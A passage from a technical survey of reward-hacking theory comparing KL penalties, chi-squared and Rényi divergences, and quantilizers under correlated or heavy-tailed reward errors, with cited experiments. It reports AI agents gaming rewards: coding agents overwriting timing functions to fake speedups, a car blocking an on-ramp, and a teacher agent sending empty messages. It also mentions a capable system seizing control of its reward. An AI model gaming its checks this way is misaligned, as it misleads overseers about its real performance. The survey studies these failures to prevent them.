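| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, shown in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared version's advantage is that a poor choice of β harms it little. Part of this advantage is expected, because the same β imposes a stronger penalty under chi-squared, and the resulting models stayed closer to the base.

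The alternative to best-of-n described earlier, whose ratio rises linearly above a reward threshold, also samples from the chi-squared optimum. Huang and colleagues prove that drawing more samples never pushes this method below a fixed performance guarantee, whereas best-of-n can keep getting worse. With a typical reward error of ε, best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best n, compared with ε for the chi-squared method. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001, up to constants. Sampling from the chi-squared optimum takes a number of draws roughly proportional to R/β, while the exponential tilt can require exponentially many.

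### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

These results assume that the reward error is small on average under the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with how designers choose a proxy. Someone managing traffic might choose average speed because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary driving. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimizing a policy for such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

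Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base. Their main theorem, which they prove with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

in standard deviations of the true reward. If the right side is positive, the policy has not hacked its reward. This suggests maximizing proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple for better proxies.

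The theorem also applies to quantilizers. With normally distributed proxy rewards, it guarantees an improvement for the 0.5-quantilizer only if r exceeds 0.60, and this threshold rises to 0.81 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 0.963 for the 0.01-quantilizer. Guaranteeing an improvement under heavy optimization thus requires an excellent proxy. For some tasks, the bound can't certify any policy, even though some policy improves on the base in both proxy and true reward.

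The divergence in the theorem compares *occupancy measures*, which are distributions over the situations a policy encounters and the actions it takes, with later steps counting for less. RLHF compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot's single response to a prompt, but they can differ greatly when actions affect what happens next. Suppose a base policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step and never returns, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. The divergence at each decision is only 0.004 nats, but if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the share of time spent in the bad state rises from a half to two-thirds.

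Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty on the average per-step divergence between action probabilities can guarantee against reward hacking. In the proof, they fix the penalty before choosing how long the task lasts. The sum of the KL divergences over all steps, with the same discounting, limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee from a budget for the whole episode.

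They tested the idea in five environments:

- **Traffic:** autonomous cars merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car learned to block the on-ramp so that highway traffic could keep moving.
- **Pandemic:** a policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward is health, but the proxy puts the price of insulin first.
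- **Language model:** a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy, and an 8-billion-parameter one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomato watering:** a robot in a small grid world earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

To penalize differences in occupancy, they train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and use its output to estimate the ratios. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

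| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
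| χ², state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The results strongly support penalizing changes in occupancy measures rather than action probabilities, especially in the glucose environment, where penalties on action probabilities did no better than the base. Support for chi-squared over KL is weaker, since KL had the best result in the pandemic environment and chi-squared led clearly only in the tomato environment. For the language model, chi-squared's main advantage was consistency. Its win rates against the base ranged from 52% to 54% over five runs, while one KL run fell to 12%.

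These experiments don't test protection against rare catastrophes. A developer would also need to know the true reward to identify the best penalty strength. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limit how much any one estimated ratio can change the reward, and drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the chi-squared divergence. A one-in-a-billion action that had become a million times as likely would fall within the part they drop.

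Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the theorem by calculating the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

gain in true reward = r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the part of the true reward that moves with the proxy. The second is the worst case for the rest. Training on this formula gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method in all five environments. However, the formula does not certify more policies, because both bounds are positive exactly when g² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ².

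Both methods depend on the correlation r, which rare harms can change drastically without appearing in the data. For example, suppose a proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and equals the true utility except that it omits the one-in-a-billion catastrophe. The catastrophe raises the standard deviation of the true utility to 31.6, so the correlation is about 0.03. At that correlation, the 0.01-quantilizer could lose about 300 in true utility under the exact formula, although the ratio cap limits its expected hidden cost to 0.1. A developer who estimated r from a million samples would almost certainly see no catastrophe and find a correlation of exactly 1.

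## What heavy-tailed reward errors do to a KL penalty

If the proxy reward has no upper limit, how well a KL penalty protects depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme scores become rare slowly enough, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

### A large rise in reward for almost no divergence

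Suppose a response from the base policy has a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. This is a *Pareto distribution*, which is heavy-tailed. Its mean is 2, and the responses that score above t average 2t.

Now build a new policy that scores above t with probability 10/t. Within the high-scoring group, and within the rest, the relative probabilities stay as they were. The high-scoring group then adds about (10/t) × 2t = 20 to the average reward, whatever t is. But the divergence shrinks as t grows:

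| t | Base probability of scoring above t | New probability | Ratio | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 22.0 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 | 100,000 | 22.0 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.00001 | 10 million | 22.0 | 0.00015 |

In the last row, the policy's average reward is eleven times the base's, but an observer would need about 20,000 of the policy's responses to expect even 3 nats of evidence that the base hadn't written them.

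Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues extends this to every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any positive ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The proof gives the region above t a total probability of c/t. This raises the mean by at least about c, because every score in the region exceeds t. The divergence is at most about

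(c/t) · log[1 / P(score > t)].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the product goes to zero. In the example, the logarithm is 2 log t.

An exponential variable with mean 1, by contrast, exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so the logarithm is t and the product stays near c. Raising the mean by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least 20 − log 21, or about 17 nats. A divergence of 0.0105 nats, which is enough for a rise of 20 in the Pareto case, can raise the exponential mean by only 0.15. Theorem 2 generalizes this result. If the base's distribution is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean returns to the base's as the divergence goes to zero.

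### From scores to language models

A developer trains a policy over texts and can't choose a distribution of scores directly. Theorem 3 constructs a policy that produces the desired distribution, under two assumptions that fit language models: each new token is added to the text so far, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The construction multiplies the probability of every text scoring above t by one factor and that of every other text by another, then derives the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. The KL divergences at each token add up to the divergence for the whole text, which is small, so they are small too.

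With a Pareto tail, the exponential tilt no longer defines an ideal policy. The formula divides by Z, the base distribution's average of exp(U/β), which is infinite for every β because the exponential grows faster than t². The training objective then has no maximum, however large β is. Even with β at a million, a threshold of a trillion raises average reward by 20 for a total penalty of about 0.0003.

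Developers might not notice if Z is infinite, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the ideal policy's reward gain from samples of the base distribution, and their convergence proof assumes that Z is finite.

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. This is reasonable, because if the Pareto rewards above stopped at a million, the row for t = 10,000 would hardly change.

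### Wasted optimization and active harm

The proxy reward U is the sum of true utility V and an error X. If V is light-tailed but the error makes U heavy-tailed, some policies with almost no divergence from the base have an enormous average U (Theorem 3), but their average V can't be noticeably above the base's (Theorem 2). Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This part of the argument doesn't require V and X to be independent.

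The theorem establishes only that optimization can accomplish nothing, which is milder than the disaster its name suggests. At t = 10,000, the policy in the table behaves like the base in 999 responses out of 1,000. If each of its high-scoring responses does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is about 1 unit, and at t = 1,000,000 it is 0.01. As long as harm has an upper limit, the loss goes to zero along with the divergence. A large loss at a tiny divergence requires the hidden cost itself to be heavy-tailed. Harm is easier to produce at larger divergences. Always scoring above 100 requires a divergence of 9.2 nats, and the policy's true utility is then whatever those responses are worth.

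In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. They also construct a case in which expected true utility falls without limit. The error in this case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse outcomes. Very high scores then come mostly from very bad outcomes, because those are most likely to have an extreme error.

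Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a milder example in which true utility is never negative and averages 1. Smaller utilities tend to come with larger errors. In one version, the error has the same 1/t² tail as above, and outcomes scoring above 100 have an expected utility of about 1/10,000, close to the worst possible. So heavy-tailed errors can lead to active harm, but only under a further assumption about which responses have the large errors.

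The theorems also don't establish whether training would find such policies. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. Their toy model has settings for the quality of ordinary responses, how often the system exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay within the limit the system has to exploit less often or give up some quality. Once exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than exploiting less often.

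They tested this with PPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, using a divergence target of 0.5. They used a reward model of the same size as the true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared to form the proxy reward. Partway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later the proxy reward passed a billion and the responses consisted largely of "the". Every extra "the" raised the reward, so training could approach the extreme gradually without first sampling a one-in-100-million response. The experiment shows that the failure can happen when the error is designed to produce it and the reward isn't clipped.

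### What selecting the top fraction achieves

To check whether the problem is specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling from the base distribution conditional on the proxy reward exceeding a threshold. A quantilizer does the same, apart from ties.

Their Theorem 5 assumes that error and true utility are independent and that true utility has a finite mean. The error must also be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when two independent draws have a very large sum, one of them almost always makes up most of it. The error's tail must be heavier than the utility's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the expected true utility of the selected actions approaches the base distribution's average as the threshold rises.

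For example, suppose true utility is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the error is independent of it. To score above t, a good action needs an error above t − 1 and a bad one needs an error above t + 1. With the 1/t² tail, these have probabilities 1/(t − 1)² and 1/(t + 1)², which are almost equal when t is large. So a high score is hardly any evidence that the action is good. The table gives the quantilizer's expected true utility for this error and for two lighter-tailed ones, compared with zero for the base distribution.

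| q | Pareto error, tail 1/t² | Exponential error, mean 1 | Normal error, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The quantilizer's cost guarantee still holds when reward errors are heavy-tailed, because its proof makes no assumptions about the proxy reward. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it can't imitate the policies in the first table, which need ratios of 1,000 to 10 million. If the proxy reward has the 1/t² tail, this quantilizer's average reward is exactly 20, and it scores above 10,000 at most one time in a million.

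With the Pareto error, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the expected true utility from 0.20 to 0.002 and allows the expected hidden cost to grow by a factor of 10,000. With a normal error, lowering q also allows more hidden cost, but it raises the expected true utility.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strongly to select on a proxy when the goal is bounded and the proxy's error follows a power law. If the proxy has correlation ρ with the goal before optimization, selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This fraction is 14% at a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

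Best-of-n has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues drew true utility and error from various distributions, with n up to 65,536. True utility had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error had infinite variance. When the error was normal, true utility rose steadily with n. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it kept rising until close to the largest n. With the infinite-variance error, optimization never raised true utility.

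### Light tails are not enough

By Theorem 4, if true utility V and error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the penalized optimum's expected true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. The tilt multiplies each probability by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). The result depends mainly on independence, which keeps the second factor from affecting the distribution of V, so true utility rises as if designers had optimized it directly.

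The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. If U is exponential with mean 1, the normalizer is already infinite at β = 1. Theorem 6, the corresponding result for selection above a threshold, explicitly states a similar condition: as t grows, the probability of an error above t + 1 must become negligible compared with the probability of one above t.

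Independence is the assumption less likely to hold in practice, and the obvious ways of relaxing it fail. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 if utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then right on average at every level of utility, and all the tails are light. But the error has a wider spread than utility, so a very high score almost always comes from a mediocre action with a large error. As the score threshold rises, expected utility tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because within the mediocre range a better action needs a smaller error to pass the threshold. The counterexample still works, since expected utility stops growing in either case.

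The gold score eventually fell in the 2022 experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility, it should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true utility, since responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

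Some kinds of dependence between utility and error don't make true utility rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the two to be correlated but keep them jointly normal, which makes the relationship between true utility and the score a straight line. True utility rises in proportion to the score if utility varies more than the error does. It falls from the start if the error varies more and has a strong enough negative correlation with utility.

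Even when no tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, a mixture of two kinds of response can make true utility rise and then fall as the KL penalty weakens. Suppose that for 999 responses in 1,000, the proxy equals the true utility, which is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining one in 1,000 games the reward model, with a true utility of −2 and a score that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At a penalty coefficient of β = 1, the penalized optimum has an expected true utility of 0.99. This rises to 1.44 at β = 0.625, then falls to 0.85 at β = 0.5 and −1.65 at β = 0.4, because optimization at first mostly selects better ordinary responses and later mostly selects the gaming ones.

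Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the 2022 result to reward errors that a smaller β magnifies, which is consistent with this account. But their formula doesn't explain why the responses with large errors should be bad. Explaining that probably requires a closer look at what reward models get wrong.

### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 7B-chat generated, which is closer to how developers use a reward model.

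To detect a heavy tail they used the *Hill estimator*. It takes the largest values in a sample and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next value down. For a tail that falls like 1/tᵃ, the result settles near 1/a as the number of values included changes. The 1/t² tail would give 0.5. The results were:

| Reward model | Texts | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Approximately normal |
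| Starling 7B | Random tokens | Ambiguous: one outlier, and a Hill estimate near 0.20 that fluctuates |
| Starling 7B | Written by Llama | Approximately normal; the Hill estimate never settles |

An estimate of 0.20 would mean a tail like 1/t⁵ if it were stable. The Llama texts show no sign of a heavy tail, and they matter most for the theorems because a chat model is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens.

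But a sample of 16,000 texts is too small to show how large rewards get at the one-in-100-million level. The team therefore used an adversarial search that replaces tokens to increase Starling's reward. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. (The paper prints this average without the minus sign, but its calculated gain requires one.) Llama's log-probability of writing that text is about −1,340 nats. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain 0.026 in average reward. If rewards were normally distributed, selecting the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's texts would produce the same divergence and raise the average by almost five standard deviations.

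Catastrophic Goodhart requires the score to grow faster than the text's improbability. To add one unit of reward per nat, a text this improbable would have to score about 1,340 above average, but the search found only 2.6. This is good evidence against an extreme tail in the region the search explored, though a stronger search might find higher scores.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were made for. In one adversarial experiment, however, a policy could submit token sequences directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which lets nonsense earn very high rewards. When the policy was trained with a KL penalty, the upper tail of its rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's. The reward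 kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

That result has two limits as evidence about tails. First, the theorems concern rewards under the base policy, but the result describes the distribution after training. Second, a tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's without being heavy in the sense the theorems require, as with the exponential distribution.

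*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports Hill estimates for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and finds that the estimates vary widely. But the paper rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. The estimates are therefore not evidence about catastrophic Goodhart, which can't happen when rewards are bounded. They do suggest that the top of the reward distribution differs between prompts, so one measurement over many prompts could miss a few with unusual tails.

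A light-tailed proxy reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues recognize that the true utility V and the error X could both be heavy-tailed and cancel, but they consider this unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take the possibility more seriously. If the true goal can go very badly wrong and the proxy doesn't register it, the error has the same heavy tail as the harm. This applies to any proxy that omits rare, enormous harms, even if every score lies between 0 and 1. Measuring scores can show how high the proxy reward could go, but not how bad the omitted harms are.

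### Rewards from agent tasks

Developers now train agents on results that a program measures as well as on scores from a reward model, and some of these measured results have no natural ceiling. In one common task, an agent rewrites code for graphics processors and earns a reward equal to the old running time divided by the new one. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups on 250 such tasks with a median of 1.42, a mean of 3.12 and a maximum of 120. These figures compare different tasks, so they don't measure the tail for any one of them, but they show how far a few results can pull up an average.

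Errors in a speedup reward can be large because the measured time is in the denominator. If an agent can make the measured time almost zero, the reward has almost no limit. If faked times were spread evenly near zero, the probability of a speedup above t would fall like 1/t, a tail heavy enough to make the mean infinite.

Agents do manipulate timing. In an early version of Li and colleagues' system, 82 of the 250 programs moved work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't measure, producing a false 18-fold speedup overall. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of task, flagged 589 agent submissions as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of them, the agent had overwritten timing functions to make its code look faster. These counts show that large errors occur, but not how their probability falls with size. Direct measurements of the tails of agent rewards seem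 scarce, although the theory gives the most reason to expect heavy tails there.

Some developers already guard against outliers. Li and colleagues rerun any program with a speedup above 3 on a second processor. They also normalize the rewards and clip them to between −1.5 and 1.5 so that no single result dominates training. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that raw speedup is prone to outliers and favors easy tasks. They replaced it with four reward levels: −1 for incorrect code, 1 for correct code, 2 for code more than 5% faster than one baseline, and 3 for code more than 5% faster than two. They report that this worked significantly better than rewarding speedup directly.

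### The price of bounding the reward

A ceiling on the reward restores the ideal policy's cap. In the Pareto example, clipping rewards at 100 affects one response in 10,000 and lowers the base's average from 2 to 1.99. Raising the average by 20 in the same way as before then takes about 1.4 nats instead of 0.00015.

The ceiling has to apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward instead would be a mistake. A policy could then get nearly all the available reward from a few extreme responses, with almost no divergence, and have nothing to gain from improving the rest.

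Clipping works well if extreme scores are mostly errors, but it introduces its own error if some of them are real. Kwa and colleagues use the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Suppose a trade earns 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise. Its true expected value is −9.01, but with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, it appears to be 0.98. In quantilization's terms, most of the loss has become a cost that the reward doesn't measure.

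Designers can avoid part of this drawback by capping gains and leaving losses as they are, because only very high rewards make the normalizer infinite. The reward would then reflect how bad the trade is. The agent would still undervalue rare successes, much as Dai and colleagues' agent earns the same reward for code that is 6% faster than both baselines as for code that is 100 times faster. For a cautious designer, undervaluing rare successes is usually better than underestimating losses.

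### Penalizing large ratios instead

Zhang and colleagues leave the reward unbounded and change the penalty. They use *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

(1/(α − 1)) · log of the policy's average of (probability ratio)^(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between the two distributions. A q-quantilizer caps that ratio at 1/q, so it limits the infinite-order divergence to log(1/q). Raising α therefore moves gradually from the KL penalty toward quantilization.

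They prove that for any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the average proxy reward if the reward's tail falls like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This includes heavy tails with θ below 1, which fall more slowly than any exponential. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t², which are heavier still. A limit of order α controls the average only if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). A 1/t² tail has infinite variance, so α must exceed 2.

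In their main experiment, they raised a proxy's scores to powers of up to 10, keeping the signs. This makes the tail heavier without changing how responses rank. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and scored the results with a stronger reward model. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. Some of the difference may come from a stronger penalty, since all the runs used β = 1 and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

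The theorem also limits only the proxy reward. Even though a quantilizer satisfies the strictest limit in the family, its benefit approaches zero as q shrinks if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true utility.

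## Can the base distribution be trusted?

A probability-ratio cap still works when reward errors are heavy-tailed, but it gives no protection if the base distribution is dangerous. If the base chooses the catastrophic action one time in a hundred, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose it every time. The base's actions may come from people or from a model that imitates them, and either can do more harm than designers expect.

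### Ordinary actions with large side effects

Taylor's worry about butterfly effects, such as a phone call causing or preventing a car crash, applies even if the base distribution exactly matches what people do. Suppose one call in a thousand causes an accident that does 1,000 units of harm, and another one in a thousand prevents such an accident. The expected harm and expected benefit of a call are then both 1 unit, so calls do no net harm on average.

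A 0.01-quantilizer keeps this balance if its score is unrelated to accidents. But suppose accidents raise the score, perhaps because the system profits when an insurer's share price falls. All the harmful calls are then in the top 1%, and the quantilizer makes one of them 10% of the time. The helpful calls score badly, so it never makes them. The expected loss rises from 0 to 100, which the bound allows because the harms alone averaged 1.

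This can happen only if the system can foresee which calls lead to accidents. A system that predicts no better than people do would rank the calls ignoring their distant effects, so the problem gets worse as prediction improves. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

Cohen and colleagues assume less about the people whose behavior forms the base distribution. Their *trusted policy* only has to avoid the particular outcomes that the designers fear. This excludes most stray accidents from the calculation, but the guarantee no longer covers harms that nobody has named.

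### What an imitator adds

Asking a trusted person for a new decision every time a system needs a sample is impractical, so the base is usually an *imitator*, a model trained on records of what people did. Training lowers KL(trusted ‖ imitator). Because this divergence is an average over the people's own actions, it heavily penalizes an imitator that gives low probability to something people do, but barely penalizes one that gives a little probability to something they never do.

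Suppose an imitator is perfect except that it assigns a probability of one in a million to a catastrophic action no human would take. KL(trusted ‖ imitator) is then 0.000001 nats, far too little for a developer to notice. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses this imitator as its base may take the action one time in ten thousand. If the action has a hidden cost of 1,000,000, the expected hidden cost is 0 for humans, 1 for the imitator and up to 100 for the quantilizer. By the rule of three, it would take about three million human decisions without the action to show, with 95% confidence, that humans take it at most one time in a million.

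Cohen and colleagues make the same point about KL penalties by showing that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a base policy while one can still have infinite divergence from the other. In their proof, the base policy is an imitator of a trusted policy. The trusted policy never takes a certain action, but the imitator takes it with a small probability, ε/2. The trained policy copies the imitator, so its divergence from the imitator is zero. The trusted policy's divergence from the imitator is below ε, but the trained policy's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

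Probability-ratio caps multiply, so if an imitator makes no action more than c times as likely as the trusted people do, a q-quantilizer built on it makes no action more than c/q times as likely as they do. But ordinary training doesn't provide a finite c.

### After an unprecedented event

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests that more data may not solve this. It concerns an idealized imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator considers every program that could be producing the trusted people's actions and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the people.

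Take any event E that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible proxy utility while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining episode, is at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the proxy utility, and v is the level of utility the policy has to exceed. ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search and a few if-statements. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it, so its bound is looser than necessary.)

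To see why, suppose the imitator is learning from the office's facilities manager. It considers the programs "act like a careful manager" and "act like a careful manager until the first power cut, then maximize savings". If there has never been a power cut, the two programs have made identical predictions, so the manager's past behavior can't be evidence for one over the other. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Every program has a variant like this. When the power fails, the imitator therefore gives the maximizing behavior a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if no manager would ever behave that way.

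The bound depends on how much data the imitator has seen only because more experience leaves fewer unprecedented simple events. These events run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching step 10^100 is far in the future but very easy to describe. A policy can imitate the base until such an event and use its whole KL budget afterwards.

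Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal proxy utility is dangerous, which the theorem does not establish. Their reason is that a capable system might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it.

### How the theorem applies to quantilizers

The proof bounds the imitator's probability for each sequence of actions separately, so it also applies to ratio caps. No sequence is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the maximizing policy as under the imitator. A quantilizer that chooses all its actions at once, in an environment it can predict, has the highest expected proxy utility of any policy that keeps this ratio at or below 1/q for every sequence. If q is 2^(−Δ) or less, the maximizing policy also meets this cap, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the maximizer on the proxy.

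With a larger q, the theorem is much less of a problem for a quantilizer than for a KL-limited policy. The table assumes that the imitator gives the maximizing behavior a probability of exactly 2^(−Δ) and that this behavior scores highest. The KL limit is 4.6 nats, the divergence of a 0.01-quantilizer.

| Δ (bits) | Imitator | 0.01-quantilizer | Policy within 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | up to 75% |
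| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | up to 38% |
| 50 | 9 in 10^16 | 9 in 10^14 | up to 14% |
| 100 | 8 in 10^31 | 8 in 10^29 | up to 7% |

Cohen and colleagues call d small, but a working search program probably needs more than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text. On these numbers, the theorem gives little reason to worry about a quantilizer with a moderate q, while a KL limit is still inadequate. However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability that the imitator assigns to harmful behavior, and a real imitator may assign it a far higher probability.

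The table also suggests a way to measure a quantilizer's power in bits. A q-quantilizer does about as well on its proxy as an optimizer that must describe its chosen strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. This is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and about 30 bits for q = 10⁻⁹.

One half of this equivalence holds for any base. In a fixed list of pseudorandom draws from the base, about one in every 1/q draws is in the top q fraction, so an optimizer can specify such a strategy by its position in the list, using about log₂(1/q) bits. The other half requires a base that favors short descriptions, as the idealized imitator does. Under such a base, the best n-bit strategy has a probability of at least about 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with q no larger than this probability chooses only strategies that are at least as good.

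Quantilization can be safer than letting a maximizer output only a few bits, because the equivalence between them concerns proxy utility, not hidden cost. "Build a maximizer" is a short description, so an optimizer with enough bits may choose it every time. People almost never build one, so a quantilizer based on their actual behavior rarely would either. The argument that quantilization is no safer is much stronger when the base is an imitator that gives simple plans more probability than people do.

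### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, was both the base policy and the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. They designed the agent so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 nats in one set of runs and 20 in the other.

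The agents learned to send empty messages. The student then often replied with nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into an episode. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several silent exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the change of spacing, and they only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

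GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base | 15.3% | 29.0% |
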